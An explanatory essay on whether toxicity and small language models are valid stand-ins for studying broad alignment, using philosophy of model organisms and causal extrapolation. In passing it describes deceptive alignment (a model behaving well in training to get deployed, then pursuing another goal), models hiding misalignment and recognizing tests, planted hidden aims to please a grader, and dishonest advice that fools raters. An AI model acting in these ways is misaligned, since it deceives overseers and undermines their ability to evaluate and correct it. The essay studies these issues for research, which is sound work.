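# When Narrow Behavioral Targets Are Valid Model Systems for Alignment Research

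## Why alignment researchers study narrow behaviors

Alignment researchers try to give AI systems the goals and values their developers intend. Much of their experimental work depends on inferences like this one: method M reduces toxic output in model A, so we can learn something from M about giving model B good values. Toxic output includes insults, slurs and threats. The models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

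This inference extends a result from model A to model B, which may be larger, newer, or trained differently. It also extends a result about toxic language to values, but a model could stop swearing and still give dishonest advice. Even a flawless experiment on model A can leave both extensions unsupported.

Researchers rarely state the inference, but they rely on it. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), researchers needed "highly misaligned" models. They trained copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on between 10 and 1,000 trivia questions with wrong answers, and used an automatic classifier to rate the toxicity of each copy's output from 0 to 1. They chose the version trained on 800 questions because it had the highest average score, 0.24. This may be a reasonable way to pick a model, and they measured harmful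 behavior separately with a wider set of prompts. But in choosing this way, they assumed that the model with the most toxic output is also the worst in other respects.

A narrow behavioral target is a specific, easily measured behavior, such as toxic language, that researchers try to produce, remove or explain in an AI system. When researchers study toxic language to learn about values, they use it as a stand-in, something they study in place of what they want to understand. A model is also a stand-in when researchers study it to learn about a different model.

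### Why values are hard to study directly

Alignment researchers ultimately want broad alignment, meaning that an AI system has the goals and values its developers intend across situations, including untested ones. Very little research measures this. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, cites a common definition of alignment that covers goals, values and behavior. But it says that current research deals only with behavior, because scientists largely do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have.

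Researchers have to infer a model's values from its choices, and it takes many choices to reveal a value. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) used a language model to label the values that Anthropic's assistant Claude expressed in 308,210 real conversations, and found 3,307 distinct values. A few were common ("helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of the conversations), but three quarters each occurred less than 0.04% of the time. Many depended on the topic. For example, "healthy boundaries" came up disproportionately when people asked for relationship advice, so a sample of conversations about code would provide almost no evidence about that value.

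A single choice is also compatible with several values. A model that encourages a user may be acting on concern for the user's welfare or on a preference for the user's approval. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with scenarios that each offer exactly two actions, with the two values under test recommending different ones. The approach follows the psychologist Milton Rokeach, who regarded values as standards that guide action and show most clearly under challenge. The study used 11,188 such scenarios to cover 66 values drawn from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude.

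Even then, somebody has to say which choice is right. Questions about values have no answer key, unlike arithmetic problems, and developers disagree about them. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that force a trade-off between two legitimate values. In one, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. Twelve leading models from four companies diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests. Some of this seems to reflect differences in what the companies want. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, while OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok leaned toward efficiency. But models from the same company diverged too, and Zhang and colleagues trace much of that to contradictions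 and gaps in the specifications that developers train their models to follow. When three AI judges checked answers against OpenAI's published specification, each pair of judges agreed only about 70% of the time.

Finally, the systems that worry alignment researchers most may not exist yet. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger wrote that he considered most current language models pretty well aligned. He worried most about models that developers would train, by rewarding success, to pursue goals in the world over long periods, as the head of a company does. Developers had not yet done much of this training. He also expected misaligned models to get better at hiding their misalignment, and he saw signs that models were getting better at recognizing tests. If he is right, good behavior in a test will become weaker evidence of alignment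 just as it becomes more important to know whether models are aligned.

### What makes a behavior tractable

Toxic language avoids most of these difficulties. A reader can recognize it in a single output, without knowing what the model would do in other situations. A program can score it, so an experiment can easily cover thousands of outputs. Suitable prompts also produce it often enough to count.

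*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) studies toxicity rather than other harmful outputs, such as dangerous instructions or private training data, mainly because toxicity is relatively easy to evaluate automatically, at least approximately. Its check looks for particular words in the output. The paper calls this definition extremely simplistic and notes that what counts as toxic depends on culture and context. Ease of measurement is a good reason to choose toxicity, but it is not evidence that toxicity resembles anything else a developer might care about.

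Other studies score toxicity more finely. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) uses 1,200 prompts from a standard collection and scores the models' continuations with Perspective API, an online toxicity classifier. The paper reports a continuous toxicity score and the probability that a continuation scores 0.5 or more.

Changes in a common behavior are easier to measure than changes in a rare one. If a model produces toxic text at a rate *p*, an estimate of that rate from *n* independent outputs has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With a rate of 10% and 1,200 outputs, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, so researchers can easily detect the effect of a training method that halves the rate. A behavior that occurs once in 100,000 outputs would probably not appear among the 1,200, either before or after training. Many of the failures that alignment researchers fear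 are also rare.

Other narrow targets have much the same advantages. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, by counting how often a model drops a correct answer for a wrong one after the user objects. Researchers measure refusal by counting how often a model declines a request, including the harmless requests that Zhang and colleagues found models turning down. Planted quirks are traits that researchers train into a model on purpose so that they know what there is to find. One example is a hidden aim of pleasing the system that grades the model's answers.

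### How developers train a language model

The experiments intervene at particular points in a model's training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is a convenient example of the training stages because it releases the data, code and intermediate versions from every stage for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI.

Training begins with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a body of text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. Each prediction error slightly changes the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The resulting base model continues text by imitating its training data, including the toxic parts.

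Developers then turn the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it to imitate examples of good responses. In preference training, they give it pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. The Olmo team finished with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for responses that do well on a check, such as correct solutions to math problems. For the largest Olmo 3 reasoning model, everything after pretraining and its follow-up stages took about 9 of 56 days. Most of the methods that alignment researchers test belong to this final part.

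The older way to train on preferences has two stages. Developers first train a separate reward model to predict which response people will prefer, and then use reinforcement learning to make the assistant score well with it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, known as DPO, that trains the assistant on the pairs directly. It treats the model itself as containing a reward. For a response *y*,

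*r*(*y*) = β ln( π(*y*) / π_ref(*y*) ),

where π(*y*) is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, π_ref(*y*) is the probability that a fixed reference copy gives to it, usually the model as it stood before DPO, and the constant β governs how far training moves the model from that copy. For each pair, training minimizes

−ln σ( *r*(better) − *r*(worse) ),

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the better response gains probability relative to the worse one. To reduce toxicity, a researcher would pair a civil continuation of a prompt with a toxic one. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) took toxicity as its case study for how DPO works, and chose DPO because it was easy to use and in wide use.

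Because DPO trains a model on the contrast between two responses, its effects can be hard to predict from the data. Blank and colleagues measured sycophancy in the smaller Olmo 3 assistant at 12% after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO, although they found no example in the preference data of a model giving in to a user's mistaken objection.

Some researchers also look inside the model at its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes a text. In one of their techniques, Liu and colleagues average the activations over responses that support a value, do the same for responses that oppose it, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction in the space of activations that they can associate with the value and compare with the directions for other values.

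Researchers check whether a model has learned something or only memorized it by testing it on held-out cases, meaning cases they did not use in training. The value of such a test depends on how much those cases differ from the training cases. For a model whose training concerned only toxic language, a conflict between honesty and loyalty is a much harder test than new toxic prompts from the same collection. *Direct Preference Optimization* left open how models trained by its method would behave on inputs unlike their training data, and the inference from toxicity to values depends on questions like this.

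### From a laboratory assistant to model organisms

Alignment researchers have argued over narrow targets for years. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) objected that most alignment work dealt with very specialized systems, tested one technique on a sub-problem, or was speculative. They argued that anyone who can address a problem directly needs a good excuse not to, and that capable general-purpose language models had removed the old excuse. So they built a text assistant at Anthropic and set out to make it "helpful, honest, and harmless", which they proposed as a definition of alignment.

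Askell and colleagues' laboratory was therefore an attempt to get away from narrow behaviors, but its assistant was still a stand-in for later systems. They shared the concern that aligning extremely capable systems could be a qualitatively different problem, and they defended work on current models as the best place to start. They also granted that their three criteria were at least somewhat subjective and could conflict. Studying the whole of alignment in one assistant makes it easier to draw conclusions about values from behavior, but no easier to generalize from that assistant to later systems.

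In *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), Hubinger and colleagues gave a new reason to study the worst failures indirectly: nobody had seen one. An example is a model that performs well in training so that it will be deployed, then pursues a different goal. Such a failure requires several abilities at once, including deception and an understanding that training is under way. Hubinger and colleagues proposed producing these components one at a time, with as much prompting or special training as necessary, then removing that help and combining the components. They borrowed the term "model organism" from biology, where it means a species, such as the fruit fly, that scientists study to learn about others. In AI safety, it usually means a model that researchers have deliberately trained to show a certain behavior.

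Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged in their proposal that misalignment induced with a prompt may work differently from misalignment that arises in ordinary training, so a remedy for one may fail on the other. They recommended that researchers build many model organisms by different routes and look for findings that hold across all of them. This is sound advice, but agreement among the organisms is weaker evidence if they all differ from the real case in the same way. One such difference may be that all of them were built to misbehave.

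Hubinger's 2025 essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* states the underlying inference more openly than most. Researchers know how to evaluate alignment in a model organism because they designed its misalignment to make this possible. They can test remedies there and "then generalize to the real case", where reliable evaluation is impossible. The practice had wide support by then. The *Singapore Consensus* recommends model organisms for checking whether safety methods work, and compares them to the mice with induced diseases that medical researchers use to test treatments. It also warns that existing tests of AI systems are often poor measures of abstract concepts such as deception.

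Whether a narrow behavioral target such as toxicity is a valid stand-in for broad alignment depends on the conclusion being drawn. Suppose that DPO halves the rate of toxic continuations in a small model on a held-out set of prompts. That is good evidence that DPO reduces toxic output in this model on prompts of this kind. To conclude that it does the same in a model a hundred times larger, we need some reason to think that the two models respond to the training alike. The conclusion that DPO can teach a model to care about the people it talks to needs a different kind of reason, one that connects toxic language with caring.

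## Which systems and which phenomena a stand-in represents

Biologists who experiment on a frog have to decide which animals they hope to learn about and which of the frog's processes to study. In *What's so special about model organisms?*, the philosophers of science Ankeny and Leonelli (2011) call the first choice representational scope, which is the range of systems to which researchers mean their results to apply, such as a single species, all mammals or every living thing. They call the second the representational target, which is the phenomenon that researchers use the organism to study, such as metabolism or a particular gene.

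Their example is the frog, whose lungs Marcello Malpighi studied in the late 1600s. Biologists have favored frogs ever since because they are easier to experiment on than mammals. A frog's lungs are much simpler than a mammal's, but they look similar and have a comparable basic structure, especially where they meet the circulatory system. In this research the target is respiration and the scope is mammals. If a biologist used the same frog to study how mammals' muscles work, the scope would stay the same but the target would change, and the similarity between the lungs would not help.

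When they start, researchers often cannot justify the scope they claim. Ankeny and Leonelli note that the grounds for it often lie outside the research project, which rests on "a sort of promissory note". Their later book, *Model Organisms* (2020), traces this promise to evolutionary conservation, the tendency of species to keep genes and processes that their ancestors had. Biologists adopted the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly before they had genome sequences to check how much these animals shared with mammals. After identifying genes that control programmed cell death in the worm, biologists did find corresponding genes in humans. But many worm and fly genes turned out to differ considerably from their mammalian counterparts. Early researchers had also assumed that small genomes were compact versions of large ones, but the amount of DNA in an organism turned out to be a poor indicator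 of its complexity.

Both scope and target can change with new evidence. The fruit fly's scope widened in 1983, when biologists discovered that some of its DNA sequences occur across the animal kingdom. The zebrafish gained a target when its signaling pathways proved useful for studying the onset of Alzheimer's disease.

### Extending a toxicity result

In alignment research, going from a small language model to a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) widens the scope, while going from toxic language to honesty, or to values in general, changes the target.

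Suppose again that DPO halves a small model's rate of toxic output. Researchers want to know whether training with DPO on pairs of honest and dishonest answers would also halve the rate of dishonest advice in a frontier model. The grid below gives the conclusions they might draw and what would have to be true for each to hold.

| | Same phenomenon: toxic output | Different phenomenon: dishonest advice |
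|---|---|---|
| Same system: the small model | DPO halves toxic output on new prompts. The new prompts must resemble the ones in the experiment. | DPO halves dishonest advice. Whatever allows DPO to reduce toxic output must work on dishonesty too. |
| Different system: a frontier model | DPO halves toxic output. The two models must produce toxic text, and respond to training, in similar ways. | DPO halves dishonest advice. The conditions for changing the system and for changing the phenomenon must both hold, and they must still hold in combination. |

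The right-hand column is about using the same method on a different behavior, not about whether training against toxic language also makes a model more honest.

Generalizing from a small model to a frontier model could fail if the small model produces toxic text because it imitates its training data, while the frontier model does so mainly when users ask for it. The same training would then act on different causes. To rule this out completely, researchers would have to study toxicity in the frontier model, and then they would not need the small one. Philosophers call this problem the extrapolator's circle.

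A finding about toxicity might not carry over to dishonesty, even within the same small model. Insults and slurs are often recognizable from the words alone, so DPO might halve toxic output just by making certain words less likely. Dishonest advice, though, can use the same words as honest advice. "This fund is safe" may be honest or dishonest, depending on the fund and on what the adviser knows about it.

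Even success in both of these cells would not establish the conclusion about dishonesty in the frontier model. Write *e*(*s*, *p*) for the percentage by which the method reduces behavior *p* in system *s*. Then

*e*(frontier, dishonesty) = *e*(frontier, toxicity) + *e*(small, dishonesty) − *e*(small, toxicity) + *d*,

where *d* is whatever remains once we have allowed for the change of system and the change of phenomenon separately. Imagine that DPO reduces toxic output by 50% in the small model and 45% in the frontier model, and that it reduces dishonest advice by 30% in the small model. If *d* is zero, it will reduce dishonest advice in the frontier model by 25%. But the three measurements cannot tell us that *d* is zero. A frontier model might give dishonest advice so skillfully that human raters mark some of it as the better response, and DPO would then train the model to give more of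 it. In that case *d* would be negative, and could wipe out the benefit.

Testing the method on dishonesty in the small model first takes few resources and shows directly whether the method works on the new target. But the small model has to be capable of dishonesty. If it gives bad advice because it hasn't learned the right answer, the experiment is about errors. Values are harder to test than dishonesty because researchers cannot yet measure them well in either the small model or the system it represents.

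### Ancestry and its counterpart in AI

Biologists usually defend a wide scope by appealing to common ancestry. Levy and Currie's *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models* (2015) gives the example of the colossal squid, which weighs about half a ton and lives so deep that biologists have no live specimens to measure. Rosa and Seibel estimated its metabolic rate from smaller, more accessible squid in the same family. They found that it probably needs far less food than other top predators in the southern oceans, and suggested that it waits for its prey instead of chasing it.

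Ancestry supports this inference because it is a common cause of traits in related species, which often share a trait because they inherited it from the same ancestor. Evolutionary theory explains why inheritance preserves many traits. Biologists can also use it to predict roughly which results will generalize, since the most basic mechanisms tend to change least.

Language models also have common causes. Two models may share an architecture (the design of the network), much of their training data, and the methods developers used to turn them into assistants. Two copies of GPT-4o with different fine-tuning are very closely related because they started from the same weights. Models of different sizes in one family, such as Olmo 3, are less closely related but were still made in mostly the same way. If models produce toxic language because they imitate toxic text, and two models learned from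 the same text, we have some reason to expect similar toxic language from both.

This is weaker support than ancestry gives in biology. Developers usually start a new frontier model from random weights, so it inherits its predecessor's recipe but must relearn everything. Researchers also have no established theory of which learned mechanisms stay the same as models grow, comparable to biologists' expectation about basic mechanisms. Zhang and colleagues found that models from the same developer do not always behave alike. A language model can also have mixed lineage if it was trained on another model's outputs, much as bacterial lineages are hard to identify because bacteria exchange genes.

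Levy and Currie regard inference from ancestry as almost unique to biology, so they might not accept the parallel. But they also describe a way to support a wide scope that does not depend on descent, which they call circumstantial evidence. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published the mechanism by which nerve cells fire, which they had worked out mainly in the giant axon (nerve fiber) of a squid. They suggested that the basic mechanism might be general, because changes in sodium and potassium had similar effects in tissues from many other organisms. Alignment researchers could similarly measure a few coarse effects of DPO on toxicity in models of many sizes and families. If the effects agreed, a detailed finding from one model would be more likely to hold in the others.

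None of this justifies generalizing from one trait or behavior to another. We may be able to learn about human kidneys from a mouse's kidneys because mice and humans have a common ancestor, but we can't learn about memory from them, in humans or in mice. All of a mouse's traits have the same ancestry, so if ancestry were enough to justify inferring one trait from another, it would justify inferring any trait from any other. Likewise, a model's toxic language and its dishonest advice come from the same architecture, data and training, but so do its arithmetic and its French. We therefore can't use shared training to identify which behaviors are good stand-ins for values.

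Toxicity may have more in common with dishonesty than with arithmetic. Developers train assistants to avoid both, and perhaps models learn to do so through a single notion of how a good assistant behaves. That would be a good reason to extend some findings from one to the other, but the claim that they share this mechanism needs its own evidence. For example, researchers could try to alter the supposed notion inside a model and see whether both behaviors change.

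Biologists also use organisms to study things they can't infer from relatedness. In one experiment that Levy and Currie describe, Wade (1977) exposed populations of flour beetles to different kinds of selection, to compare selection among groups with selection among individuals. Wade did not think the results applied especially to beetles or to insects. The beetles served as a theoretical model, as a set of equations might. Theoretical models support conclusions by analogy, so the researcher has to identify the features the model shares with its target and argue that these are enough. Using toxicity to study values is closer to Wade's experiment than to estimating the colossal squid's metabolism from its relatives.

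Alcoholism research shows how difficult it can be to argue that a stand-in represents a target phenomenon. Mice are an established stand-in for humans, but critics doubted that they could represent alcoholism, which seems to involve free will and complicated social relations. Mice are also reluctant to drink alcohol when they can have water. Ankeny and Leonelli report that researchers responded with detailed criteria. The animals had to drink the alcohol themselves, in amounts large enough to affect them, and for its effects instead of its taste or calories. They also had to be willing to work for it and to develop tolerance and withdrawal symptoms.

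These criteria let researchers proceed without taking a position on what causes alcoholism. Some of them also limited their work to genetics and physiology, and left social and behavioral factors to people who study humans. They were then studying only part of alcoholism, but they still called it alcoholism. Alignment researchers can do the same thing when they score toxic language and report the results as findings about alignment.

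### Doubts about neural networks as model organisms

Some philosophers doubt that neural networks can be model organisms at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) presents these doubts in terms of scope (the systems to which researchers can extend a result) and target (the features they can take it to represent). Animals belong to well-defined groups with a shared evolutionary history, which limits both. Neural networks share no evolutionary history with animals, and engineers often make them perform a function differently from animals. Researchers also only partly understand how neural networks work, which makes it hard to say what they represent and in what respects.

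The entry also reports Hardalupas's (2021) argument that there is no principled basis for extending results from neural networks to a definite class of organisms or phenomena. Hardalupas would classify the networks as Krogh organisms. The physiologist August Krogh observed that many problems are most conveniently studied in a particular animal. He and Christian Bohr used tortoises to study lung function because a tortoise's windpipe divides high in the neck, which makes it easier to study each lung separately. Biologists choose a Krogh organism for an unusual feature that makes a problem easier to investigate, and they don't need to believe that the animal is typical.

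These doubts are about networks as stand-ins for people and animals. They are much weaker when one language model stands in for another, since the two often have similar architectures and data. But if we do not know how a small model comes to produce toxic text, we can still hardly say whether a frontier model does it the same way.

Hardalupas's label may fit the choice of behavior better than the choice of network. Researchers study toxicity largely because a program can score it, much as Krogh and Bohr studied tortoises because of where the windpipe divides. Toxicity can still be a useful stand-in. The squid with the giant axon is one of the encyclopedia's examples of a Krogh organism, yet Hodgkin and Huxley could suggest a general mechanism because they had evidence from other species. Researchers who want to generalize from toxicity likewise need evidence from other behaviors.

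Convenience can also bias the choice of stand-in. Levy and Currie discuss a complaint by the biologists Bolker and Raff that the species that are easiest to experiment on tend to lack important features of the living world, such as complex life cycles. Behaviors that are easy to score likewise probably lack some of what makes values hard to study, including their dependence on context.

### What the rival accounts demand of a toxicity study

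Philosophers disagree about how model organisms support conclusions about other organisms. The disagreement matters in practice, because the accounts call for different evidence.

Levy and Currie treat a model organism as a specimen of a wider class, so inferences from it are only as good as the evidence that it represents that class. A toxicity researcher would therefore have to name the class. It is easy to argue that slurs represent offensive language, but that class excludes flattery and polite lies. The class of all behaviors that developers do not want includes them, but toxic language may be unusual in that class because it is so easy to see.

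The biologist Jessica Bolker distinguishes two roles that an organism can play in research. An exemplar represents a larger group to which it belongs, and a surrogate substitutes for a particular thing that researchers cannot conveniently study. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a surrogate has to respond to manipulation as its target would, but must match the target only in the processes relevant to the study. If toxicity is a surrogate for dishonesty, it does not have to be typical of a larger group. Researchers could apply several training methods to both behaviors and see whether the methods that work best on toxicity also work best on dishonesty. Ankeny and Leonelli object that model organisms often play both roles. Toxicity may also play both, but researchers would then need evidence for each role.

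A researcher must also specify what carries over from toxicity to honesty. Sartori (2023), in *Model Organisms as Scientific Representations*, argues that every inference needs a local key, a rule for translating a property of the stand-in into a property of what it represents. A map's scale is a key, as is a rule for converting a drug dose from an animal's body weight to a human's. Other keys match parts by their function. For example, the protein that does most to organize DNA folding in vertebrates appears at only 28% of the corresponding boundaries between folded regions in fruit flies, where other proteins probably matter more. Sartori's key therefore pairs the fly's set of proteins with the human set that does the same job.

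Sartori contrasts local keys with the broad background of theory, data, methods and institutions that surrounds a model organism. This background can help researchers show that a claim is true, but they first need a local key to specify the claim. For example, the finding that DPO halves toxic output could translate into the claim that DPO halves the rate of lies, or into the weaker claim that DPO makes lies less likely but leaves the model fully able to tell them. These claims need different evidence, and a paper that mentions only "implications for alignment" does not make either of them.

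Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda argue in *Representing with model organisms* (2025) that the organism is a carrier, and that the model is only those of its features that researchers select and interpret as a mechanism. One of their illustrations is the Phillips-Newlyn machine, a device from around 1950 in which water flowing through pipes and reservoirs represents money flowing through an economy. The machine needs a pump to run, but the pump does not represent anything. The flow of water has to resemble the flow of money in certain ways, but the machine as a whole does not have to resemble the British economy.

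On this view, the overall similarity between two systems matters only so far as it bears on the similarity between the two phenomena being compared. Even if a small language model closely resembled a frontier model in design and training, a researcher who wanted to use the small model's toxic language to learn about values would still have to show that toxic language and values are alike in the relevant way.

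Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda's later paper, *Modeling versatility as the hallmark of model organisms*, argues that scope belongs to each model that researchers build on an organism, not to the organism itself. Of three models built on the mouse, one might apply only to mice and their close relatives, another to all mammals, and the third to nearly all animals. Similarly, one small network might yield a finding about grammar that holds for almost every language model and a finding about toxicity that holds only for models with similar pretraining data. Calling the network "representative of large models" would hide this difference, so researchers should state the scope of each finding separately.

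Marcel Weber would worry less about what toxicity represents. On his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, model organisms are valuable for causal inference, because controlled interventions on them reveal causal relationships that researchers can then generalize. A toxicity study would therefore most need a well-controlled intervention. Researchers could compare DPO on pairs of civil and toxic text with the same amount of training on neutral pairs, to find out whether the contrast between civil and toxic text causes the improvement.

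Weber also emphasizes the techniques that come out of work on model organisms. Levy and Currie cite a method for switching on chosen genes, which biologists developed in fruit flies and then extended to frogs, zebrafish and mice. Similarly, a technique for finding a direction associated with toxicity in a model's activations might prove just as useful for honesty, and researchers could try it without assuming that the two behaviors are alike. Pointing to such techniques is probably the easiest way to defend research on toxicity, but it doesn't support the idea that findings about toxicity also hold for honesty.

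Some organisms are used only as indicators, which is even further from representation. Rabbits once served as pregnancy tests because they reacted to human hormones, and nobody had to treat them as models of human reproduction. The researchers who chose their most misaligned copy of GPT-4o by its toxicity score used toxicity as this kind of indicator. That is reasonable if toxicity reliably rises and falls with other kinds of misalignment, whether or not they share a mechanism.

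Ankeny and Leonelli judge a model by its plausibility, which they define as the degree to which a research community accepts the use of an organism as a model and can fit that use into its existing knowledge, questions and methods. Plausibility can change quickly. For decades most plant scientists passed over thale cress because it had no commercial value and it was hard to produce mutations in it. In 1986 a simple technique for producing mutants appeared, and with the help of generous government funding, thale cress became the leading model plant.

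In a review of the book, Bolker objects that this makes a model's quality depend on what scientists believe about it, and neglects validity and mechanisms. Whether knowledge carries over to other species depends on how well the model matches their biology, "not just how well researchers believe it does so". Ankeny and Leonelli could reply that they set out to explain how communities come to accept their models, and they do say that a model can be plausible before there is much evidence for it. That is fair, but it means plausibility cannot justify an inference. Toxicity is a very plausible model in their sense, because alignment researchers already have classifiers, standard prompts and earlier results to compare with. But they would have all of these even if toxic language and dishonesty had nothing in common.

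## How extrapolation can be justified

A research community can accept a model system and still be wrong about what it shows. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel asks what would justify extrapolation, which means inferring that a causal relation found in one population also holds in another, when the two probably differ in ways that affect that relation. Toxicologists extrapolate when they infer from studies of rats that a substance causes cancer in humans. Officials extrapolate when they expect a welfare-to-work program to succeed across a country because it succeeded in a pilot.

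Steel and his critics write about populations of people and animals, but a population can also consist of language models or of user requests to one model. Each extrapolation concerns the same causal relation in a different population, so their arguments bear most directly on scope.

### Simple induction

The easiest policy is to extrapolate a result unless there is a reason not to. Steel calls this simple induction, and sometimes it works. Reiss (2018), in *Against external validity*, gives the example of parachutes, which prevent injury so effectively that differences in how easily people's bones break hardly matter. We can therefore safely expect them to work for people who have never been in a test.

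Most effects are smaller and more fragile. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) describes a program in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that gave young children and their mothers extra food, health care and nutrition advice. Independent surveys found that severe malnutrition fell by at least 33% among children aged 6 to 24 months. A similar project in Bangladesh had little or no effect. There, men did the shopping, mothers-in-law ran many of the households, and food meant for mothers and children often went to the rest of the family.

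Trott points out in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that simple induction is also easier to apply when we know less. Someone who knows almost nothing about two populations knows of no differences between them, so the rule allows the inference. If a careful study then finds a difference, the rule no longer allows the inference and doesn't cover what to do next. A researcher uses the same reasoning when they assume that a small model's results hold for a frontier model because nobody has shown otherwise, and this assumption is easier to make the less anyone knows about the frontier model.

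Making simple induction stricter does not help much. Reiss argues that if any difference counts as a reason for caution, the rule never permits extrapolation, because there are always differences. If only a compelling reason counts, the rule permits too much. For example, species vary so widely in what poisons them that a result in one often doesn't show what will happen in another, but this variation is not a compelling reason to expect a different result, so the rule would still permit the extrapolation.

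### The extrapolator's circle

The natural remedy is to ask for evidence that the stand-in and the target are alike in the ways that matter. This leads back to the extrapolator's circle, which Steel's book is an attempt to escape. Step by step, the problem is this:

1. Researchers extrapolate because they cannot find out directly whether X causes Y in the target.
2. The extrapolation is justified only if they know that the stand-in and the target are alike in whatever determines whether X causes Y.
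3. To know this, they must know how X affects Y in the target.
4. If they know how X affects Y in the target, they already know whether X causes Y there.
5. So they can justify an extrapolation only when they do not need it.

*Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) reduces the problem to three variables. Suppose X causes Y in population A through Z. To check that population B works the same way, we might confirm that X causes Z in B and that Z causes Y in B. But we would then have shown that X causes Y in B, and the study of A would have contributed nothing.

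Steel avoids the conclusion by denying premise 3. Researchers need to know something about the target, but they may not need to know everything. Premise 1 is also less absolute than it sounds. As Reiss notes, researchers can nearly always study the target in some way, but they usually can't experiment on it. The practical question is therefore which partial knowledge is enough.

### Comparative process tracing

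Steel's answer is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out, stage by stage, how the cause produces its effect in the stand-in. They then use what they know about related systems to identify the stages where the stand-in and the target are most likely to differ in a way that would change the conclusion, and compare the two at those stages. Toxicologists look at metabolism, for example, because how the body breaks down a compound often determines whether the compound causes cancer.

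His main case is aflatoxin B1, a compound produced by mold that grows on food. It caused cancer in rats but not in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer than others, but many of them also had hepatitis B, a major cause of liver cancer. Feeding aflatoxin to volunteers would have been unethical, so toxicologists had to work out whether humans were more like rats or more like mice.

Researchers compared how mice, rats and humans metabolize aflatoxin B1 at several stages. In phase I, the body converts aflatoxin B1 into another compound. All three species did this in a similar way, and mice did it fastest, so comparing only this phase would have given no evidence that mice were safe. In phase II, the body makes the new compound harmless. Mice were extremely good at this, while rats and humans were not.

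In rats, the compound then bound to the DNA of liver cells, which developed unusually many mutations in which an adenine-thymine pair replaced a guanine-cytosine pair. Researchers found the same kind of mutation in human cells in the laboratory. They also found it in activated oncogenes (genes that can drive cancer) in rats given aflatoxin, but not in untreated rats. Steel concludes that the rat was a better model for humans than the mouse.

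The experiments on rats showed that the whole process can end in cancer. The comparison with mice identified a stage where the process can stop, and the human evidence showed that people resemble rats at that stage. None of these findings alone would have justified extrapolating from rats to people.

The comparison also hinted at the size of the effect. Trott reports that aflatoxin bound to DNA in larger amounts in human cells than in rats, which suggests that the effect in rats is a lower bound for the effect in humans. But Trott notes that the human cells were in a dish while the rat cells were in living rats, so the setting may explain part of the difference.

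### Why a late stage can stand for earlier ones

Researchers can often skip the early stages altogether. Khosrowi represents the aflatoxin process as a chain,

C → X → A → Z → B → E → Y,

where C is exposure to aflatoxin, Y is cancer, and the letters between them are intermediate stages. Suppose that every influence of C on Y has to pass through E. Steel calls such a stage a bottleneck. If a change in C produces a change in E in the target, the influence has made it through X, A, Z and B, even if nobody has observed them. These stages may differ from the stand-in's, but not in a way that blocks the influence. If E does not change, something earlier must be different, although we cannot say what. In the same way, someone who gets water from a kitchen tap knows that the pipes under the street are connected without digging them up.

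The extrapolation relies heavily on two assumptions. The first is that every route from C to Y passes through E, and the second is that E leads to Y in the target as it does in the stand-in. Comparing the stand-in and the target at E cannot test either assumption. In the aflatoxin case, general knowledge of how mutations cause cancer supports the final step, from E to Y.

The conclusion is also modest. Russo (2009) explains the theorem behind it in *Comparative process tracing*, a review of Steel's book. Suppose X raises Y in the stand-in, and no route from X to Y counteracts another. Then X raises Y in the target population if and only if the process runs undisrupted in more than zero percent of its members. A substance that causes cancer in one person in a million meets this condition. That may be enough for a toxicologist to call the substance a carcinogen, but a developer choosing between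 training methods needs to know how large their effects are.

The theorem's condition about opposing routes could easily fail for a language model. Training might make a model more careful but also better at hiding the mistakes it still makes. The number of mistakes that reach users could then rise or fall in the next model, depending on which effect is stronger there.

### Unknown and changing mechanisms

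Howick and colleagues doubt that researchers usually know enough about mechanisms to extrapolate this way. They cite drugs that suppress extra heartbeats. Doctors gave these drugs to patients after heart attacks, believing that extra beats led to sudden death. A trial then randomly assigned 1,827 of these patients to one of the drugs or a placebo. Ten months later, 4.5% of those taking encainide or flecainide had died of an irregular heartbeat or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% of those on the placebo. The drugs had set off a harmful process that nobody suspected. Two groups of patients could have looked identical at the supposed bottleneck, the extra heartbeats, while the drugs killed people by another route.

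Other mechanisms can also mask the effect of the one researchers have traced. In the laboratory, the herbal remedy St. John's wort increases the activity of enzymes that help break down about half of all known drugs, including many steroids. But a clinical study suggested that it did not lower the concentration of certain steroids in patients, presumably because the body compensated. Howick and colleagues add that some drugs occasionally have the opposite of their usual effect, as when epilepsy drugs cause seizures.

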